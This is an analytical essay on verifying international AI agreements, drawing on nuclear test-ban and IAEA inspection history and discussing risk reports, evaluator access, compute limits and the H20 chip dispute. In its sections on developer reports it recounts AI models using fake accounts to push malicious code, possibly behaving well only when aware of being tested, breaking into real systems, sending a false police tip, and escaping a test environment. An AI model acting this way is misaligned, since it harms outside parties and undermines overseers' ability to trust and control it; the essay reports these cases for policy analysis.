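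Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because signs of military use would be buried in a system's code, and both armies and companies are likely to use AI for many purposes. They suggest that governments might do better to set rules for behaviour than to limit capabilities, although a violation would then be visible only after it had done damage. Their data cover complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors, so they provide no direct test of a limit on compute.

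### A worked example

Suppose two rival states are negotiating a limit on some weapon. Let *t* be the access each gives the other's inspectors, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The other numbers in this example are invented and have no units.

A state gains 6 by cheating and loses 10 if it is caught. Inspectors detect cheating with probability *t*, so the expected penalty is 10*t*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 10*t* is at least 6, or when *t* is at least 0.6.

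The agreement is worth 5 to each state, but access at level *t* exposes secrets, which does 10*t* of harm. A state will therefore accept the agreement only if *t* is at most 0.5. Deterring cheating requires more access than that, so the states can't reach an agreement that works, even though both would like one.

Now suppose that engineers halve the exposure with a device like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory. The harm from exposure falls to 5*t*, which is never more than 5, and any level of access from 0.6 to 1 works.

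More powerful instruments do not necessarily help. If they increase both detection and exposure by half, the expected penalty and the loss from exposure both become 15*t*. The states then need *t* to be at least 0.4 but will accept no more than 0.33.

| | Access needed | Access accepted | Exposure cost at the access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | At least 0.6 | At most 0.5 | 6 |
| Exposure halved | At least 0.6 | Up to 1 | 3 |
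| Detection and exposure both raised by half | At least 0.4 | At most 0.33 | 6 |

In all three cases, inspectors need a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat. An agreement is possible only if they can reach that chance before the harm from exposure exceeds 5. Agreement therefore depends on how much detection the states get for each unit of exposure.

Satellites can help because they need no access. If they already gave a 20 per cent chance of detection, and inspections added to it, *t* would need to be only 0.4 under the original terms. The loss from exposure would then be 4, which both states would accept.

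In practice, exposure is unlikely to rise in proportion to access. A few visits might settle most of the inspectors' questions, while most of the secrets might be in the last few rooms, which would make partial access more useful than the example suggests. The example also treats exposure as a simple loss for the host, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the danger is that the other side will use what it learns to attack or to gain an advantage in an arms race.

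### Three inspections or seven?

The 60 per cent in the example was calculated, but real governments have no such figure and must decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, treats whether verification is "adequate" as a political judgement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay mainly about AI, illustrates her point with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963.

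In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. A 1963 US government paper concluded that the Soviets mainly feared that inspectors would collect information on targets for a nuclear attack.

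The number of inspections under negotiation changed considerably. A chronology in TIME records that in 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". Kennedy wrote in December 1962 that the Americans had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, in a conversation without an interpreter, had offered between two and four. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven. In April the Western governments offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a newspaper report (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, Papers Past).

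Better knowledge of Soviet earthquakes explains some of the American movement, but not the choice of seven inspections. Suppose, as a guess, that there were 20 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year and that one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three visits a year would give them a 15 per cent chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give them 35 per cent. If the Soviet Union held one secret test a year for three years, their chances of visiting at least one test site would be about 39 and 73 per cent. Real inspectors should do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors, though they might visit the right place and find nothing. A seismologist could improve these estimates, but whether 39 per cent was enough depends on how much three secret tests would matter and how much the Soviet government feared being caught.

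Opponents of a test ban could also use technical uncertainty to raise the standard for verification. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor. This method could work, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, how hard the cavity was to dig and what other signs the work would leave. Daley notes that opponents could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters could stress how hard the method would be.

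Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a way to improve detection without exposing much more. His *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* noted that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the remote far east, in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. The Kuriles had no important military installations, and the main ones on Kamchatka were easy to exclude. Wiesner suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. Testing secretly outside the usual earthquake zones would still be risky because, as Kennedy had told Khrushchev, a tremor there would be highly suspicious.

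Nobody found out whether this would have worked, because Khrushchev refused all inspections in July 1963. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the governments limited only the tests they could monitor from outside. It is weaker evidence that the gap between three and seven inspections was the real obstacle. Wiesner was unsure whether the Soviet Union wanted a full ban, was bargaining hard, or had a leader who could not accept more than three inspections for domestic political reasons.

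### What the theory leaves out

Many scholars have blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks on each side could have had all the monitoring they wanted if monitoring had not been dangerous. Their reply assumes that some amount of monitoring would have satisfied the hawks. But an opponent who dislikes the agreement itself can always think of another way the other side might cheat, as the argument about underground cavities shows.

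Domestic politics can also change how a government judges the harm of exposure. At a meeting of the Soviet leadership in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him. The disorder threatened generals' careers more than the country's safety, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspection had been largely an attempt to hide weaknesses.

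Coe and Vaynman explain this by saying that Soviet leaders reassessed the military risk. But if any change of mind about exposure counts as support for the theory, the theory becomes hard to disprove. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. In her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a New Books Network summary.

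The model also leaves out concerns about prestige, which a scanner at a factory gate does nothing to address. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists the wish to win over public opinion among the problems in the early test-ban talks. In 1962 Kennedy considered going along with a British plan because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that a government may fear looking too eager, because its rival could then demand concessions in an unrelated dispute.

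The model also assumes that the watching state will punish any cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the worked example, if a state caught cheating had a 50% chance of being punished, the expected penalty for being caught would fall from 10 to 5. Even complete access would then not deter a state that stood to gain 6 by cheating.

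Coe and Vaynman also simplify by leaving out false alarms. In their model, the watching state may miss cheating but never suspects an innocent rival. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but acknowledge that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state could keep its word and suffer anyway. Iraq's 2002 declaration is an example. They also treat the running costs of inspection as negligible beside the cost of an arms race. That may be true for a superpower, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that negotiators have also had to deal with financial costs, disruption to industry, privacy rights and the need for new laws.

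Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out fairness, its most important omission for the Additional Protocol. Their results depend on whether an agreement makes the two states better off in total, not on how they divide the benefit. A government in the model would accept a very unequal agreement as long as it gained something. Real governments sometimes refuse agreements they consider unfair, as Brazil says it does.

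## What would an inspector have to see to check an AI risk level?

A nuclear inspector's basic job is counting. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that a plant gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item, and the agency checks that the figures balance. Inspectors can do this at Brazil's Resende plant without seeing the centrifuges, and they never have to decide whether uranium is dangerous.

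A risk level is a judgement about what a model might do, so inspectors have no physical material to measure. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. Some older inspection procedures never required that kind of judgement.

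### How honest parties can disagree

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the American company that makes the Claude models, shows how one developer arrives at a statement about risk. One chapter deals with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The chapter's argument consists of eight claims, most worded as probabilities. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did, it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

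Two teams could accept all of this wording and still disagree about whether the company was under a ceiling. In the table, each team turns the words into percentages and multiplies them. The percentages are invented.

| Step towards a catastrophe | Wording | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has severe misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely | 1% | 5% |
| It also has the hidden capabilities to act on it | Unlikely | 10% | 25% |
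| Safeguards fail to stop it | Prevention somewhat likely | 30% | 45% |
| All three happen | | 0.03% | 0.56% |

If the agreed level were one in a thousand, or 0.1 per cent, team A would report compliance and team B a violation. Their results differ by a factor of almost 20, even though neither team has lied or made an arithmetic error.

Anthropic also claims that its list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient. This is a question of completeness too, but an inspector cannot settle it by visiting an undeclared building, because the list might omit a way of failing that Anthropic has not thought of.

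Even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument. Anthropic tracks how much AI speeds up its own research, because very fast progress could outrun its safety work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company expects problems to begin at around double the earlier pace. In its public report, it put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*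 (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even people who agree about what a model did may disagree about how risky it is. In a safety test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Better training would mean the risk has fallen, but if the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested, the result is weak evidence of how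 they act in ordinary use.

These disputes are hard to resolve because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra adds that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Good scores on behavioural tests are also hard to interpret, since training may have taught the models only to do well on the tests.

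An inspectorate would therefore need people whose judgement both sides respected, and hiring them would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspectorate would recruit from the companies it inspects and would probably lose staff to them, and those staff would take with them what they had seen during inspections.

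### Opening up one declaration

Suppose Norland, the invented country, has joined an AI agreement and declares that the risk from its advanced AI is below the agreed level. To test that declaration, inspectors would need access to most parts of the country's AI industry.

| What inspectors would open | What they want to find out | What else they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and training logs | What Norland could have trained, and what it did train | Where its chips are, who supplied them, and how its developers build models |
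| The model and its test results | What the model can do and how it behaves | Its military value and its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | What would stop a dangerous user or a dangerous action by the model | Where the protection is thin |
| Internal use | What unreleased models do inside companies and ministries, and what systems they can reach | Research plans, source code and perhaps intelligence work |
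| Possible undeclared models and data centres | Whether the declaration is complete | Whatever else happens at the places they visit |

The chip inventory is the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting. Krawec suggests that developers or data-centre operators could submit a hardware inventory report listing chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would be confidential, as declarations to the IAEA are. Krawec rates the idea as sound but not very feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a report. Even if the report stayed confidential, the inspectorate would know where a country's most valuable computers are. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants, some governments would worry about this as much as about industrial spying.

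Training logs are more sensitive than the inventory. A log that records how much computing went into a model may also record what data the developers used, which settings they tried and which experiments failed. A competitor who read only about the failed experiments could save months of work.

To test the model itself, inspectors could send it questions without receiving a copy. Handing over a copy would be far more serious, because whoever has one can run the model without its developer. But even limited testing is sensitive, because developers normally run cybersecurity tests with the relevant safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do. Inspectors would therefore be working with the version that an attacker would most like to have. Their results would also indicate fairly well what Norland's armed forces could do with it.

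Inspectors would have to check safeguards separately, because a capable model with strong protections may be less risky than a weaker one with none. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses, and revised its view of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. An inspector's report on such a gap would help the developer, but also anyone who wanted to misuse the model before the developer closed the gap.

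An inspector who looked only at the products a company sells would miss some of its most capable models. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 and that its staff "heavily used" to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. The risk from such a model depends partly on which systems it can reach and who is monitoring it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the August report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Other companies also use agents internally, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

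METR's later work at Anthropic suggests how much access this kind of checking takes. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. It also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence because evaluators who work inside a company may come to rely on its goodwill. Rival states would worry instead about giving inspectors so much access. It is hard to imagine the American government letting six inspectors, some of them perhaps Chinese, log in to a leading developer's systems like employees.

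Anthropic limited what even a friendly evaluator could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept its main conclusions in the published version, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw everything might have reached a different conclusion. Under a treaty, the rival government would most want to check the evidence, but by Anthropic's reasoning it would also be the most worrying government to show it to.

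The last item in the table, undeclared models and data centres, is the hardest to check. Nuclear inspectors can find a particle of uranium in the dust of a building a state has described as a warehouse, but training a model leaves no such trace. AI inspectors would need a lead, such as a shipment of chips or a report from an insider, and it might point to a military base or an intelligence service. A model can also be missing from a declaration for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026, according to thezvi, so a model completed a day later would not be in it. A gap of a few weeks could matter a good deal for AI, though it matters little for a uranium mine.

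### Can developers' own reports be trusted?

Norland's government would depend on its developers for most of the information in its declaration. Developers already publish risk reports, mostly voluntarily. A gap in one of these reports does not break a treaty, because no agreed AI risk level exists, but the reports give some idea of how far an unchecked declaration could be trusted.

In October 2026 three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident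 that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

So METR agreed with the conclusion without agreeing that the report had established it. The difference would matter to a rival government, because reassurance based on what models cannot yet do weakens with each new model.

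METR had come to similar conclusions before. In March METR (2026) accepted the result of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk anyway, partly because the sample was small. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Inspectors who had to approve a model before release would not have any evidence from after it.

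The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and October are a better test of whether its reports were complete. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

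The count of three was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, but had missed some from tests with internet access. It found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

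METR had not discovered the fourth incident, which came to light because records were being prepared for an outsider to see. Similarly, the prospect of the Additional Protocol led Canada and Sweden to correct old nuclear declarations. The second search was very thorough, but a suspicious government might not be satisfied with Claude reviewing its own transcripts.

In October the company disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported on the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall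 impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The tip did little harm because it ended up marked as spam. But until Anthropic noticed it, the company could have sincerely signed a false declaration that nothing of the kind had happened. South Korea's government said it had been in that position over its scientists' laser experiments.

OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers concerns contact with outside evaluators. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated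 Press story, Korbak wrote that the company said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

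OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even to an evaluator it has invited in, but the dismissals could deter other staff from speaking up whether or not the researchers broke the rules. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. Insiders are among the few people who can tell an inspector what a declaration leaves out, as Soviet defectors did about biological weapons.

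Anthropic appears so often here because it publishes long reports and lets outsiders criticise them. If a company published nothing, mistakes like the miscounted survey answers would not be on record, so these examples don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI is the worst developer. A right to outside scrutiny is also of little use if nobody exercises it. According to thezvi, a trust entitled to request an outside review of Anthropic's report had not done so.

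### What is visible from outside

Rival governments can learn a fair amount about each other's data centres without permission. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest one operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. In November, Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

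If a private research group can estimate this, intelligence services can presumably do better. But electricity use is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Epoch notes that Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, so a Chinese data centre would do less computing than an American one using the same amount of electricity. An observer who did not know which chips the Chinese data centre used could easily overestimate its computing capacity.

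An inspector who knows a site's capacity also still knows little about what its computers are doing. Suppose, using illustrative round numbers rather than Epoch's, that a site the size of Colossus 2 has 500,000 chips and that each carries out 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. The site could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the amount used to train the most powerful systems of 2024, in less than six hours. A site with 7 per cent of that capacity would need a little over three days. Either site could do this within a week and spend the rest of the week answering customers' questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

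Harack, Trager and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Monitoring from outside can reveal a state's broad activities, such as its investment in chips and electricity, but states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computing. Public information could fill some of the gaps. The IAEA has a database that automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and other material about nuclear programmes, and analysts check the entries by hand. A similar database for AI would be more useful for raising questions than for answering them, but Krawec considers it one of the easiest measures to introduce because it would not need the consent of any state or developer.

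States might also have to agree not to interfere with this kind of monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that protect national technical means from interference and seven that ban concealment, all in agreements between two parties. An AI treaty with many members that included such a promise would have no precedent among the treaties they studied.

### Why compute is a weak stand-in for risk

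The risk from a model can change while the amount of compute used to train it stays the same. This is a problem for limiting compute and leaving the judgement of risk to others. That approach is appealing because chips are physical objects, which Harack and colleagues note makes them easier to control than data or algorithms.

Copying a model can increase the risk it poses without changing its training compute. If a plant gives away ten kilograms of uranium, the missing material shows up in its accounts, whereas a developer that gives away a copy of a model still has the original. Training the model may have taken months and a vast data centre, but copying it takes very little computing, and the new owner's training records will contain no trace of the original run. The risk can also differ between copies with the same training compute. One may be answering customers' questions behind several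 layers of safeguards, while another has no safeguards and can access a power company's control systems. To judge the danger, inspectors would have to know who has copies, how many are running and what they are allowed to do.

A limit on training compute also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a treaty limits a single training run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year (both figures are guesses). After three years, a developer could build the model that the limit was meant to prevent with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an eighth of the limit, without violating the treaty.

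The members could lower the limit to keep up, but this would bring smaller sites into the system. Using the same round numbers as before, a site with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity would need about 33 days to carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about four days for an eighth as many. More data centres would then be worth inspecting, and each inspection would expose more of the host's other work. A lower limit would also catch more harmless projects, whose owners would have good reason to complain.

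It is hard to predict how fast the limit should fall. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 procedures for inspecting chemical weapons still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. They estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so AI inspection procedures would need continual revision. If rival governments had to agree to every revision, the rules could easily fall one or two generations of models behind.

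To plan for difficult conditions, Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones. On those assumptions, they conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

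Other measures might track risk more closely than compute does, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested one based on how well a model predicts text. Compute would still help inspectors decide which models to examine first. A very large training run is a good reason to ask for the model, its test results and a list of its users, and Norland would then have to decide how much of that to hand over.

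## How do these fears appear in objections to AI limits?

No government has faced Norland's choice about how much to hand over, because there is no treaty text. But in their statements and actions on international control of AI since 2025, governments and developers have raised four objections that bear on inspection: inspection would expose secrets, rivals would cheat, the inspector would not be neutral, and the burden would be unequal. The American government, the most important opponent, mostly rejects international control as such, so it rarely discusses inspectors.

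### Where governments stand

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration has kept to this position. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September Trump promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership in AI (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for it (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

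Trump also denies that the danger is serious. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three times in three days that month when Trump pushed back against calls for safety rules. A government that thinks the danger is invented has no reason to accept even the most discreet inspection. Wasil notes that founding the IAEA took a consensus about the threat, which the atomic bombs of 1945 had made obvious.

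China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

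China has given up little so far by supporting oversight in general, because that support does not commit it to letting anyone into a particular data centre. It may also have more to gain from limits. Daley points out that a country that is behind may welcome an agreement that weakens the leader's advantage, while a leader who expects a lasting lead has little reason to join. But a country that is behind may also refuse a freeze that would lock in its inferiority. A freeze on nuclear missile numbers in 1964 would have done this to the Soviet Union.

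The clearest official support for verification comes from other countries. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification". They also want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. The 20 countries, which include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, all have an Additional Protocol in force. The list published on 21 September included none of the five nuclear-weapon states and none of the Protocol's holdouts. Most of the 20 would have few advanced models for inspectors to examine, so their support is weaker evidence than an American or Chinese signature would be.

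In November a further group of governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Agreeing to this is a much smaller step than accepting inspectors.

Governments seldom cite nuclear or chemical inspections when they discuss AI. The leaders' call refers only to "existing international mechanisms", without naming the IAEA or the OPCW. American and Chinese officials do not appear to have based their objections on either. Analysts such as Wasil and Daley draw the comparison, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested the IAEA as a model. Trump came closest to invoking an older treaty in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly an AI verification system "that everyone can trust" to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.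 His plan would use AI to help inspectors and did not provide for inspections of AI itself.

### Inspection would expose secrets

Developers have expressed this objection most concretely by acting on it. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study of its research. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some of them hard to describe without revealing what they covered. An inspectorate reporting to a treaty's members would have the same difficulty, and its readers would include rival governments.

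Anthropic is nevertheless inviting more outsiders in. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. So Anthropic's worry is mainly about information leaving the company. Chemical companies took a similar view in the 1990s, but they stood to lose foreign customers without a treaty, which gave them a reason to compromise that AI developers do not yet have.

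Governments have more to lose than companies do. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. While checking that a run had stayed below a limit, a monitor might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which data centres did national-security work. The monitor could also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI. A host therefore has to guess what its rival could infer from the data in five years, as well as now.

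Daley thinks this could set off a cycle in which the host fears exposure and restricts the data, leaving its rival less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Most of these steps occurred in the 1963 test-ban talks, but only an AI agreement would have the added problem that the technology it limits also improves spying.

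American eavesdropping in Iraq supports the objection most strongly, because the scanners that helped inspectors find hidden weapons also picked up communications among Saddam Hussein's guards. Supporters of verified limits can reply with the example of Brazil's Resende plant, where inspectors confirmed what they needed to know without seeing a centrifuge because both sides had agreed which measurements would be enough. This reply works well for a limit on chips or compute, but it is less convincing for a judgement about risk, since METR's most informative evidence was also what Anthropic most wanted to hide.

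### China's questions about the H20

AI's closest equivalent to a dispute over monitoring as espionage began with the H20, an American chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers and made weak enough to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales by requiring a licence. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

Meanwhile, American politicians were looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking more powerful chips to China. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Exporters would have to report to the government any chip found somewhere it should not be. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July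 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip returns a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is enough to show that a chip sold to a German company has not gone to China, without revealing what the chip is computing.

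On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. It asked the company to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip or control it, and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited the American calls for location checks. It also said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish evidence of a flaw in the H20 itself.

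Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they had no kill switches or spyware either. He argued against ever building in any of these, because hackers and hostile governments would find them. He was addressing Washington as much as Beijing. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme to give the government access to encrypted phone calls, which failed after researchers found weaknesses in it.

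Even after the denial, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, and the authorities urged Chinese companies to avoid it, especially for government work. In the same month, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips to detect any diversion to China. The trackers showed that American officials were willing to hide monitoring equipment in goods that might end up in China, though they were not evidence of a backdoor in a chip, because they were in the packaging or the servers.

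No public evidence of a backdoor in the H20 appears to have emerged since. China may have sincerely feared one, but it also had other reasons to discourage purchases. It wanted its companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and it had just seen Washington block H20 sales and then allow them again within three months.

Nvidia could not easily have proved its innocence. A modern chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and to show that none serves a hidden purpose, Nvidia would have had to open the design to Chinese experts, exposing its own secrets to satisfy a suspicious inspector. Iraq had a comparable problem with its 2002 declaration, though it also had a long record of lying.

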